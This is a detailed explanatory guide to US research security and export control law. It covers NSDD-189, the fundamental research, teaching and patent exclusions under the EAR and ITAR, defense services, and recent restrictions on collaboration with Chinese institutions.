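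Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Before awarding a grant or contract, each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate, and it must review its awards periodically. The directive's last sentence prohibits any restriction on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

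NSDD-189 sets a simpler rule than the Corson panel proposed, because it leaves out the panel's milder limits for borderline cases. This gives researchers more certainty. A professor who accepts a classified project knows in advance that the work needs cleared staff and secure rooms, and one with an unclassified grant should not discover halfway through that the sponsor objects to a Chinese student or a conference talk. The drawback is that an official who is slightly worried about a project has to choose between a very heavy restriction and none.

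### What a presidential directive can do

The White House (1985) announced the policy as guidance to the heads of executive departments and agencies. Such a directive guides how officials use their discretion. It cannot repeal or amend a statute, and it does not bind Congress or a private company that sponsors research. A later president can replace it without a vote or a public comment period. Courts generally treat such documents as internal management, so a university would probably lose if it sued an agency merely for ignoring NSDD-189.

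The clause about statutes limits the directive further. The Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act are statutes, so the directive does not by itself free any research result from export control. Scientists rely instead on the exclusions in the regulations, which the State and Commerce Departments wrote and could rewrite.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary on NSDD-189, described academics' relief but warned of a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers. The loophole is most likely the clause about statutes, which also means that Congress can restrict unclassified research without contradicting the directive.

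### Reaffirmations, labels and contract clauses

In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice wrote to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, that NSDD-189 remained in effect. Her assurance covered only the period in which the administration was reviewing export control policies that affected basic research. In a May 2010 memorandum, Ashton Carter, then the Defense Department's head of acquisition, told the department's staff to treat basic research, and most applied research performed on a university campus, as fundamental research, and not to write contracts that restricted its publication or the involvement of foreign researchers. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, titled an item in its September newsletter "DOD Reaffirms Commitment to NSDD-189".

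Agencies found ways to restrict research without classifying it. One was to label information "sensitive but unclassified", a phrase that had no single legal definition and that officials used more widely after 2001. In 2010, President Obama replaced the many agency labels with one system, controlled unclassified information. This standardized the labels but kept a category between classified and open, which NSDD-189 had tried to avoid for fundamental research.

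Contract clauses were a more direct problem for universities. A sponsor could require its approval before publication or for each foreign national on the project. In 2004 two university associations published a survey in which 20 institutions reported 138 such clauses. A university that accepts one may also lose the export control exclusion for the project, so a clause added by a contracting officer can affect a laboratory more than NSDD-189 does.

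### The case against open research with China

The most detailed criticism of current practice is *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025 by the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It identifies about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. The papers involved more than 300 grants, and over 700 of them had partners affiliated with China's defense research and industrial base. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number of papers with such partners at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. That sum appears to be the American funding behind the projects rather than money sent to China.

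These counts show that collaboration is common, but they do not measure harm. A shared byline can mean years of joint experiments or one set of measurements. Papers also appear long after the work, so an author may have done the research before joining the listed employer. COGR mentions concerns about the accuracy of the committee's data.

The committee's case studies are more worrying. One concerns fundamental research on nitrogen with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which allegedly led to advances in high-yield explosives and helped China's nuclear weapons program. Another concerns an American professor who worked on defense-funded research and had a 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution. According to a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the partnership helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. That account may exaggerate a national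 success, but it is better evidence than a count of papers.

The committee accepts that much of this work is legally fundamental research but replies that "legality does not equal strategic prudence". Its best argument is that a collaborator learns a great deal that never appears in the paper, including raw data, failed experiments and answers to questions asked in the lab. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) describes a case that supports this. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody succeeded from published sources alone, and everyone who built a working laser had spent time with someone who had already built one. The case also suggests that publication alone gives a rival less than one might fear.

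The committee also complains that some defense officials regard fundamental research as low-risk because of NSDD-189 and therefore see little need to examine it. If so, they have misread the directive, which requires agencies to consider classification before every award and to keep reviewing awards afterwards.

### The case for keeping the policy

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied research security for the National Science Foundation in 2019. Its report, *Fundamental Research Security*, found that some Chinese conduct violated research ethics but that the scale of the problem remained poorly defined. JASON recommended keeping the principles of NSDD-189. It wanted universities to treat a failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity, and it discouraged using the controlled unclassified information category to restrict areas of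 fundamental research.

The National Academies have taken a similar position. Their 2007 report on science and security after September 11 urged the government to honor the directive. *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), a later Academies report, argued that the United States no longer leads in every field, so restricting access to particular technologies protects the country less than it once did. American scientists now have more to learn abroad than they did in 1985, so they would lose more if other countries shut them out.

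The AAU, which represents leading research universities, makes the same point about defense research. It argues that fundamental research collaborations supported by the Defense Department add to America's competitive advantage. The AIP, a federation of physics societies, quotes a joint letter in which the AAU and another association accepted that some collaborations should be illegal. They said Americans gain more from many others, including work with China on global health, than they would from a complete break.

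This side of the argument has fewer numbers to support it. The House committee says it knows of no comprehensive study showing that Americans learn as much from Chinese defense-linked partners as those partners learn from them. That is a fair complaint, though the committee's own figures do not show the net effect either. The disagreement is also partly about scope. The committee's strongest examples involve weapons-related fields and institutions with military ties. They are hard to answer with general praise of openness, but they are poor grounds for restricting influenza research with a civilian hospital.

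The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* takes a position between the two. It calls for rationalizing a status quo in which information is supposed to be both widely shared and kept from adversaries. But it also argues that present efforts do harm by excluding talented researchers with foreign connections. It proposes shifting attention from university faculty to risky technologies and to private companies, the source of most patented or sensitive technology.

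### New restrictions in 2025 and 2026

NSDD-189 allows restrictions set by statute, and Congress has begun to impose them. According to the AAU, section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 prohibits Defense Department funding for universities that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with certain listed foreign institutions. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, keeps this "1286 List" of institutions it considers a threat to the research it funds. The fiscal 2026 act extended limits on such collaborations for one year and, the AIP reports, kept case-by-case waivers.

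John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wanted to go much further. His SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk. It would also have restricted them from sharing unpublished results or expertise with those institutions even after a grant ended. Congress left the bill out of the fiscal 2026 defense act, as the AAU noted.

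A successor, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), followed in May. At a July event recorded in FDD's *Countering the CCP's Exploitation of U.S. Academic Research* (2026), Senator Jim Banks said that he and Moolenaar had put much of the bill into the new defense authorization act, then moving through Congress.

The Defense Department has meanwhile tightened its own rules. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* describes a January 2026 memorandum that prohibits fundamental research awards to companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies, creates a shared repository of risk reviews, and adds annual spot checks. The House committee had recommended a much broader measure, a ban on research collaboration with every entity on any federal restricted list. In March the department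 updated the matrix its staff use to judge foreign influence risks in proposals they have selected for funding, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026).

The White House has supported these measures. Its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, says that American research "remains open", and proposes automated vetting of applications and continuous monitoring of funded projects. The strategy builds on a January 2021 presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, which requires influential researchers to disclose foreign ties. The July report on science says that America "published the papers" without securing the benefits, but its main remedy is to turn discoveries into products at home. The White House budget office has also proposed new rules for federal grants generally, which Ropes & Gray (2026) say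 include restrictions on foreign collaboration.

The Pentagon's most forceful step was to order 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, mostly with Chinese universities and military training institutions (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, August 2026). To stay eligible for federal research funding, the universities had to end "problematic partnerships" and report to the Department of War by August 31. In October, Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reported that universities were cutting ties.

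It is debatable whether the order is consistent with NSDD-189. Declining to fund a Chinese military company is a decision about who gets the money, which the directive leaves to agencies. Making a university end a research partnership looks more like a restriction on the "conduct" of research, and if the research is unclassified and fundamental, the department needs a statute to justify it. Section 238 may provide that justification where the partner is on the 1286 List. The justification is less clear for other partners, but a university that depends on federal grants has little reason to challenge the order.

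## When are research results free of export control, and when are they not?

Section 734.8 of the EAR contains the exclusion for dual-use research. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security currently publishes excludes technology and software from the regulations if they arise during, or result from, fundamental research and are "intended to be published".

The exclusion matters most before a paper appears, because afterwards anyone can rely on the rule for published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a project by a British and an American university to identify what transmits Marburg virus. If nobody has restricted publication of the results, or of any technology given to the researchers, the two universities can discuss methods and findings without a license, and foreign nationals can work in the American laboratory without a deemed export.

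An American professor can likewise tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished university research on engineered ceramics. BIS adds that the professor should probably assume someone will debrief the visitor later about anything of military value. The warning has no legal effect, but it shows that BIS knows the exclusion lets useful information out.

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports generally need a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the list's license requirements do not apply when a collaboration with a listed organization stays within fundamental research. Funding rules and Treasury sanctions are separate and may still prohibit the collaboration.

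### What counts as fundamental research

Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition does not depend on how dangerous the subject is or how close the work is to a product.

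The 2015 draft copied the wording of NSDD-189 and added separate definitions of basic and applied research. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble to the 2016 rule that it dropped these because they would add words without changing the outcome of any case. It maintains that the shorter definition has the same scope as the directive's.

BIS also added software, after 32 commenters objected that the draft covered only technology. They argued that scientists may write up their findings in "natural-language or computer language". A program that a laboratory writes during its research can now have the same status as its data. BIS refused two commenters' request to exclude physical products too. If the research qualifies, a laboratory that builds a new laser can discuss the design freely, but it may need a license to ship the laser.

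Paragraph (b) defines "intended to be published" mostly by the researchers' freedom to publish, not their state of mind. Results meet the test "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction. On the wording of paragraph (b), even raw data and failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish and which the House committee on China worries about, are outside the EAR if nobody has restricted them. BIS's published answers are slightly stricter and mention both freedom to publish and an intention to do so. A scientist who privately sends a foreign laboratory a production recipe, with no plan to publish it, would be unwise to rely only on being free to publish it.

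### Reviews that leave the exclusion intact

Many sponsors and employers insist on reading a paper before it appears. Section 734.8 lists three kinds of prepublication review that do no harm:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily
- a sponsor's review solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor supplied
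- a review of work by scientists at a federal agency, or at a research center that the government funds for its own needs, under that institution's system for releasing information

The word "solely" limits the sponsor's review to checking whether a paper reveals the sponsor's own secrets. If the sponsor will also consider whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, the Bureau of Industry and Security advises that the research no longer qualifies, even if the sponsor would need the researcher's voluntary cooperation to keep them secret.

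The rule doesn't limit how many days publication may be delayed. BIS had proposed that researchers must be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but dropped those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often delayed for reasons unrelated to their content. In *ITAR Amendment* (2015), a letter to the State Department, three university associations (AAU, APLU and COGR) wrote that almost all agreements with industry include a review for proprietary and patentable information, which typically takes 30 to 60 days.

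A clause that simply holds papers "pending review" is riskier. Florida International University's *Definitions and Further Information* treats it as a restriction on publication. This is the university's interpretation, but it is sensible, because a sponsor with no deadline can block a paper without refusing it.

### When the government is the sponsor

One commenter on the 2015 draft argued that the government could restrict research it had funded only by classifying it, which is close to what NSDD-189 prescribes. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that this was "incorrect", because the EAR let it control unclassified technology too. Even so, the EAR treat the government's restrictions more leniently than a company's.

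Researchers who volunteer for government review keep the exclusion if they follow the review and any resulting controls when they release their work. In BIS's example, a government-funded group studying anthrax bacteria accepts a national security review of its papers. If the reviewers restrict one method, that method becomes subject to the EAR, but the project's other results remain outside the EAR.

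Some contracts impose specific national security controls. For example, the government may reserve the right to refuse publication, forbid researchers to show drafts to foreigners, or limit which nationalities can join the project. A general reminder that export control laws exist, or that the government may classify the work, is not a specific control. Under a note to section 734.8, results of research subject to specific controls qualify once the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish.

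The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this to a contract that gave the Defense Department 90 days to review each paper and a veto over foreign staff. BIS answered that researchers who abide by the contract's controls "need not be concerned about violating the EAR", but those who share results in breach of the controls could face export penalties, including criminal ones. This answer seems more lenient than the note, because the researchers are not yet free to publish during the 90 days. A university that relied on the answer could quote it in its defense, but the regulation carries more legal weight.

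BIS says the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information", so a scientist who publishes results in breach of a sponsor's contract is answerable under the contract and other laws, but not under the EAR. A scientist who breaches the contract by sending the results privately to a foreign colleague may also have violated the EAR.

### Results can change status

Results that start out under restriction qualify for the exclusion once every restriction has expired or the sponsor has removed it. But once a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result proprietary or otherwise restricted, the result becomes subject to the EAR.

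A decision to keep research results secret is not retroactive. Suppose a laboratory emails a description of a new fermentation method to a Brazilian colleague in March and decides in June to keep the method secret. The March email remains lawful, but the laboratory must check whether it needs a license before it sends an improved version in July or teaches the method to a new Brazilian student.

The same rule applies to a scientist who leaves a dangerous detail out of a paper for security reasons. BIS advises that only the omitted detail becomes subject to the EAR. This is reasonable, since that detail is the part most worth controlling, but it gives the cautious scientist a legal duty they could have avoided by publishing everything.

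### Inputs stay controlled

The exclusion covers what a research project produces. Under a note to paragraph (a), it does not cover controlled technology or software released to researchers to conduct the research.

Suppose a chipmaker gives a university group an unpublished manufacturing process so that the group can study defects. The group's findings may be outside the EAR, but the process itself is still controlled if the parties have agreed that the group may not publish it. If a member of the group is a Chinese national, the company must then find out whether it needs a license before it shares the process. If the agreement instead lets the university publish the process freely, BIS says the EAR do not apply to the transfer. This fits the definition of "published", which covers material submitted to such researchers for publication.

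Universities objected to the distinction between inputs and results. Six commenters told BIS that its draft note narrowed NSDD-189 arbitrarily. In a joint letter, AAU, APLU and COGR objected to a matching note in the State Department's draft, arguing that the directive does not separate the conduct of research from its results. They were right that the directive protects both. But without a distinction like this, a company could pass controlled know-how to almost any foreign scientist by attaching it to a research project. BIS simplified the note but kept the distinction.

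Equipment and materials, such as the virus sample that the vaccine company's co-author wanted, also stay controlled. The University of Mississippi warns its researchers that they may need a license to send controlled equipment to a foreign collaborator even if their contract does not limit publication or participation. The exclusion also does not cover services, such as training foreigners to use weapons.

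### Side agreements

Research results can lose their exclusion from export control even if the university's contract places no limits on publication, because the EAR's definition of fundamental research depends on whether "the researchers" have accepted restrictions. A professor might accept one by signing the sponsor's non-disclosure agreement covering the results, or by promising in an email to hold a paper until the sponsor is happy with it. An agreement that protects only the data the sponsor supplied is less serious, since the group can still publish its findings.

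Florida International University counts restrictions that researchers accept "explicitly or unofficially", including those a main contractor passes down to the university, and it counts limits on citizenship as well as on publication. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that changing which nationals work on a project to satisfy a sponsor can destroy the exclusion and expose the investigator and the university to penalties. The EAR's definition refers to "restrictions" in general, so it may well cover an informal promise to staff a project only with Americans.

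### Companies and universities

The EAR's exclusion applies to companies as well as universities, and did so before 2016. A paragraph headed "Corporate research" in an earlier edition of the rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013) treated a company's research as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" its scientists were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary or specific national security reasons.

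In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reorganized the section by merging its separate rules for universities, federal laboratories, companies and everyone else, and by removing references to the type of institution wherever they made no difference. BIS wrote in the preamble that it did not intend the proposed revision to change the section's scope, and reported that five commenters supported applying the concept of fundamental research wherever the research takes place.

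Eleven commenters asked BIS to keep a sentence presuming that university research is fundamental. BIS left the sentence out, reasoning that results either meet the criteria or do not. BIS still applies the presumption in its published answers, though a restriction on publication can rebut it. Companies have no such presumption, so they have more reason to keep records of what their scientists were free to publish.

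The ITAR exclusion is much narrower. Section 120.34(a)(8) covers only research at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.", so company laboratories and foreign universities cannot use it. University research also loses the exclusion if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the US government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The section does not list reviews that leave the exclusion intact or specify what happens when a restriction ends. The university associations pointed out that it also does not directly address results that researchers intend to publish but have not yet published.

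The State Department (2015) proposed to fill some of these gaps. Its draft would have explicitly covered unpublished results and extended the exclusion to any research the US government funded even in part, wherever it was done. But it would have required researchers to be free to publish "without any restriction or delay", with no exception for a sponsor's review for proprietary information. The associations objected that a project would fail this test even if the sponsor read the paper and found nothing to remove. Universities would then have needed licenses for the foreign nationals involved before such projects could start.

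The State Department never adopted the draft, and the current ITAR text does not mention ordinary sponsor reviews, so their status remains uncertain. However, the department described the draft as consistent with the existing rule apart from the extension to government-funded research, which suggests that it may already have considered such reviews disqualifying. A university working on weapons-related technology should not assume that a clause that is harmless under the EAR is also harmless under the ITAR.

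### Three contracts

Suppose a company funds a university chemist to study corrosion-resistant coatings governed by the EAR. The grant gives the company 60 days to review each paper before publication, solely so that it can file patent applications. The work still qualifies as fundamental research, and the results are outside the EAR even during the 60 days. The chemist can show them to a Chinese doctoral student or email them to a colleague in Brazil. Careless disclosure might harm the company's patent rights, but that is between the chemist and the company. If the chemist later agrees to the company's request to withhold a curing temperature as a trade secret, that temperature becomes subject to the EAR.

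Now suppose the contract requires the company's approval before any paper is published. The results are subject to the EAR from the first experiment, even if the company has never refused a paper. The student can probably keep working if the coating technology is EAR99, but the university must apply for a license if the technology's ECCN requires one for China. Once the company approves a paper without conditions, the information in it is no longer subject to the EAR, even if a journal doesn't print it for months. Many universities refuse such contracts, according to the three associations.

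The third case is a company's own laboratory, where managers review all the work and decide what to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a physicist at such a laboratory who wanted to compare results on high-powered lasers with a Vietnamese colleague. If the company can use its review to withhold results, those results are subject to the EAR while the review is pending, and any that it withholds remain so. Once the company clears results that the physicist intends to publish, the two colleagues can discuss them before the paper appears.

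As BIS reads the rule, work by scientists at such a company can be fundamental research even though they have always accepted some proprietary restrictions. Its answer about the physicist depends on whether the company has cleared the particular information, much as the old paragraph on corporate research did with the words "to the extent that".

When an AI company publishes a paper about a new model but withholds the training code and weights, the methods and measurements in the paper are outside the EAR. So was the draft once the company had cleared it for publication. The code remains subject to the EAR because it is unpublished software, even if the paper describes what it does. The weights, which are the model's learned parameters, also remain subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software.

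The company may not need a license to send the code or weights abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required one to export the most advanced unpublished weights to many countries. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

The company's researchers can explain anything in the paper to a visitor from a foreign laboratory. But if they explain a method of filtering training data that the company left out to protect its lead, they may be releasing technology that is subject to the EAR. Details they cut only to save space are different, because the company would have let them publish those. The finished paper doesn't show why a detail was left out, so the company should record which details it is withholding when it clears the draft.

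## Can controlled subjects be taught in class?

American universities can teach most dual-use subjects, including controlled ones, to students of any nationality without an export license. Courses about weapons are harder to teach without one. The EAR exclude information that an academic institution releases in its regular courses, however specialized. The ITAR exclude general principles that schools and universities commonly teach, no matter who explains them or where.

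### Where you teach it, or how general it is

The EAR's exclusion, in section 734.3(b)(3)(iii) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text, covers information and software that an academic institution releases through "instruction in a catalog course or associated teaching laboratory". Stony Brook University's *Education Activities and Export Controls* breaks this into three conditions. An academic institution must release the information, must do so while teaching a course or its laboratory class, and must list the course in its catalog.

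The test does not depend on the subject or on who attends. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said that a professor needs no license to teach a graduate course on designing and manufacturing very high-speed integrated circuits, even if some students come from countries to which exporting the technology would require one. If the professor explained an unpublished process from the course to the same students as a consultant to their employer, that could be a deemed export.

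The ITAR's definition of technical data, in section 120.33(b) of the eCFR text, excludes information about "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The exclusion does not mention courses or catalogs, so an engineer at a missile company can explain the rocket equation to a foreign customer outside a course. But a university cannot exempt the dimensions of a particular missile's fuel injector by including them in a catalog course, because they are not a general principle.

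The principle must also be commonly taught. A new method of steering aircraft might be general enough for a textbook, but if only one professor teaches it, the exclusion may not yet apply. University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information* lists "principles not commonly taught" among the exceptions to its general rule that teaching is free of export control. It tells instructors with advanced or sensitive courses to find out which agency's rules govern the technology and then apply that agency's test.

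In a 2015 draft rule, BIS tried to combine the two tests. Information would have been excluded only if it both concerned general principles commonly taught in schools and was released by an academic institution in a catalog course. BIS meant to match the ITAR's wording without changing the scope of its own rule. According to BIS, 27 commenters replied that the draft narrowed the exclusion, because the words "general" and "commonly" could bring courses with advanced or novel content under control. The circuits course might well have failed the combined test.

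Commenters suggested restoring the old wording or changing "and" to "or". BIS agreed that the draft could be read too narrowly and restored the old wording. Changing "and" to "or" would also have excluded general principles outside the classroom. The difference is probably small in practice, since principles that universities commonly teach are in textbooks and therefore already published.

### A seminar on unpublished results

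The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its treatment of the circuits course does not change if the professor discusses unpublished results from the laboratory, even if the government funded them. The professor must still obey other laws and the terms of the grant or contract.

Neither answer requires the results to qualify as fundamental research. A professor who has given a sponsor a veto over publication might therefore breach the contract, but apparently not the EAR, by presenting the results in a seminar. This is generous, and relying on it heavily would be unwise because BIS was describing an ordinary course in which the professor mentions current research. A seminar set up to pass a sponsor's secret process to one foreign student would be hard to defend as instruction.

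The exclusion covers only what the professor releases by teaching. If the class discusses one graph and the professor later emails the full dataset to a former student in Brazil, the email needs another justification, such as the exclusion for fundamental research.

The ITAR have no equivalent for unpublished results. Measurements of how a particular warhead's heat shield burns away are not a general principle, so a professor needs a license or an exemption before showing them to a foreign student, unless the work is fundamental research.

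### Company courses, online courses and foreign campuses

The EAR's teaching exclusion does not cover courses taught by companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered whether the EAR applies to a company's proprietary courses on designing and manufacturing high-performance machine tools. It answered that the instruction is "most likely subject to the EAR" because the company is not an academic institution. Before 2016, the answer in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* was an unqualified "Yes".

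Both versions add that the course's contents might still count as published if the course met the test for an open conference, with a fee based on the cost of the event, not the cost of producing the information. A course that one customer commissions for its own staff would fail this test.

The answer is less certain when a university gives the course. Suppose an engineering school designs a one-week class on machine tools for a single foreign manufacturer. The school is an academic institution, but the class is not in its catalog and nobody else can enroll. As the rule is worded, the exclusion does not apply, and Stony Brook University requires a license review for teaching that falls outside it. BIS's published answers do not address whether the exclusion would apply if the school added the class to its catalog but still admitted only the manufacturer's employees. The school would be safer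 if it taught only published material.

Those answers do not mention online courses either. A school needs the teaching exclusion for an online course restricted to enrolled students, but hardly needs it for lectures that anyone can watch on a public website, because those are published. The rule refers to a catalog course, not a classroom, so a degree course taught by video should qualify just as one taught in person does.

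For weapons-related material, an open online course is riskier than a classroom. The ITAR does not control general principles in any medium, but DDTC could treat posting anything more specific as an unauthorized export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the circuits professor could teach the same course at a foreign university without a license. The University of Nevada, Reno also applies the exclusion to teaching in the United States or abroad. Equipment remains controlled, as it does for research, so a university must still check whether it needs a license to ship a laser to its teaching laboratory in Singapore.

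The Code of Federal Regulations' *Educational information* (2001) stated explicitly that the teaching exclusion did not apply to encryption software. The present paragraph on teaching omits this statement, although a note below it keeps encryption source code in electronic form subject to the EAR. The University of Nevada, Reno still lists encryption as an exception, and a cautious instructor would treat it as one before giving foreign students a working program that is not publicly available. In *Junger v. Daley*, a law professor challenged the rules that prevented him from posting encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law, but the dispute did not concern what he could teach in the classroom.

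### Describing a system without explaining how to build it

Teachers, salespeople and journalists often need to explain what a controlled machine does. The EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the list of exclusions in 2016. BIS also advises that information about an item's basic function or purpose does not meet the definition of technology. A specification that gives only size, weight and required performance probably does not meet it either, as long as it leaves out what a manufacturer would need to build the item.

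The ITAR's definition of technical data excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose" and general system descriptions of defense articles. In the 2020 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the definition of a defense article, which covers models and mockups that reveal technical data, contains the same exception. A model that shows only a tank's general layout should therefore be uncontrolled, but one that reveals how the armor is put together may be controlled.

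The EAR's exclusion for system descriptions depends on whether they reveal anything proprietary, while the ITAR's depends on whether they are general. In 2015 the State Department proposed requiring both by excluding only "non-proprietary general system descriptions", but the current ITAR text does not require the descriptions to be non-proprietary.

A lecturer can tell a class that a heat-seeking missile carries an infrared sensor, which detects a jet's hot exhaust and steers the missile towards it. Explaining how to make the sensor's coating, or how the missile distinguishes a jet from decoy flares, would go well beyond a general description. A detailed drawing also doesn't become "basic" marketing information because it is printed in a sales brochure. In between, the lecturer has to use judgment, because neither set of rules specifies how much detail is too much.

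### When teaching is a defense service

Under the ITAR, an instructor may need approval even without disclosing technical data, because the regulations also control *defense services*. The definition in force in June 2026, given in eCFR's *Defense service*, covers assistance, including training, that helps foreign persons design, make, repair, operate or use a defense article. It also covers military training of foreign units and forces, including informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice, whether in the United States or abroad.

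Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that even public domain information and the results of fundamental research can be part of a defense service if they are used to train a foreign military unit. The regulations' wording supports this reading, because the exclusion for general principles applies to the definition of technical data, and the definition of a defense service has no matching exclusion. A professor can teach aerodynamics to an ordinary class that includes foreign students, but might need approval to give the same lectures to a foreign fighter squadron.

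Teaching about items on the Munitions List is not always a defense service. A course on the history of the tank, for example, does not train anyone to build or drive one. Stagg, the law firm that sued the State Department, wanted to teach the public about the ITAR using published weapons data, and the appeals court found that it needed no license. New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* is therefore too broad when it says that the catalog-course exclusion does not cover Munitions List items because teaching about them "qualifies as a defense service". The exclusion does not cover those items because it is an exclusion from the EAR and cannot free anything from the ITAR.

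DDTC normally authorizes defense services through a *technical assistance agreement*, a contract that it approves in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service* lets an American company teach basic operation and maintenance of a defense article without such an agreement, if the recipient lawfully received the article or is authorized to receive it. A company licensed to sell naval guns to a foreign navy can therefore show the crew how to fire and clean them. This exemption does not cover more advanced maintenance, but a broader one covers maintenance training for NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden.

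In July 2024 the State Department proposed rewriting these rules to move military training into a new entry on the Munitions List and add another entry for paid help with foreign intelligence activities, even if no weapon was involved. Both entries would have exempted training and advice "entirely composed of" the same commonly taught principles that the definition of technical data leaves out. Because of the word "entirely", a standard radar course for foreign officers could lose the exemption if one session covered tactics for evading radar. The exemption also would not have applied to help with a particular defense article, which a different part of the definition of defense services covers.

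The department also said that "training" already includes giving foreigners the means to run their own training and helping them develop a course. It proposed adding the word "consulting" to make this clear, and said it did not intend a new level of control. If that reading is right, an American professor who writes a missile-maintenance curriculum for a foreign air academy may be providing a defense service even without teaching any students.

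The Association of University Export Control Officers (AUECO), which has more than 500 members, welcomed the exception, but its *Comments on International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) asked the department to extend it to catalog courses, student exchanges, fundamental research and subjects outside science and engineering. Under the draft, an American could have taught calculus to a foreign army without approval, but might have needed approval to teach it military history, economics or a language. AUECO had a good point, because the department did not explain why history lectures would be more dangerous than physics lectures. AUECO also asked whether an exception for medical and translation services would cover training paramedics or translators.

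The State Department had not adopted the proposal by June 2026. Until it does, an American who teaches a foreign military unit has no express exception to rely on, even for basic mathematics.

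## What happens to information in a patent or under a secrecy order?

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In return, US law requires the application to describe the invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest database of open-source intelligence.

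Both sets of export rules exclude information disclosed in patents. But the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies block publication of a patent application through a secrecy order.

### What a patent frees, and what it doesn't

Section 734.10(a) of the EAR excludes from the regulations technology contained in a patent, or in an open (published) application, that is available from or at any patent office, including foreign ones. A company can therefore send a Brazilian factory a patented process for making a heat-resistant alloy without looking up an ECCN. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of exclusions does not cover anything under a secrecy order.

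The ITAR's entry, section 120.34(a)(5), mentions only patents. An application may be public for years before the USPTO grants or refuses a patent. One could argue that publication by the USPTO, after defense agencies have had a chance to object, is an approved "public release". But this reading isn't explicit in the text, and a cautious exporter of weapons data would wait for the patent.

Patenting can still be a good option for the engineer with notes on a missile part, who had few safe ways to publish them. The government screens every patent application, so DDTC would find it hard to object that the engineer didn't ask permission. For the engineer's notes on a dual-use sensor, patenting is riskier than posting them on a website, which the engineer can do without consulting anyone. The government would review a patent application and could impose a secrecy order. But posting the notes before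 filing would forfeit patent rights in many countries.

The exclusion covers only what is in the patent document. Suppose a company patents a coating and describes a workable range of curing temperatures, but keeps its exact schedule and its method of spotting bad batches as trade secrets. Those details are still subject to the EAR, and an employee can easily disclose them while explaining the patent to a foreign licensee. A patent application can omit such details because it has to teach a skilled reader how to make the invention, not how to manufacture it profitably. Inventors are also supposed to disclose the best method they know, but since 2011 courts have not been able to invalidate a patent because they didn't.

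### Filing in another country

An unpublished application can contain controlled technology, so sending it to a foreign patent office is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security has delegated approval of these exports to the USPTO, which grants permission through a *foreign filing license*.

Under section 184 of the patent statute, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a foreign filing license to file a patent application abroad before filing in the US or within six months afterward. Once a US application has been on file for six months without a secrecy order, the applicant can file abroad without a license. The rule depends on where the inventor made the invention, so it also applies to a German engineer working in Ohio.

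USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) says that filing a US application counts as requesting a license to file abroad, so most applicants don't have to make a separate request. Those who want to file abroad before filing in the US, or before the license would normally arrive, can petition for faster treatment. USPTO expects about 7,100 such petitions a year, plus 144 for retroactive licenses from people who mistakenly filed abroad without a license. Without a retroactive license, these applicants can lose their US patents.

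The license covers foreign patent filings and the work of preparing them. If a company emails an unpublished invention to a drafting firm in India to have a *US* application written, the company must comply with the EAR or the ITAR as it would for any other export.

### From application to secrecy order

Congress first let the government withhold patents during the First World War. The 1951 Act, now sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the US Code, made the power permanent.

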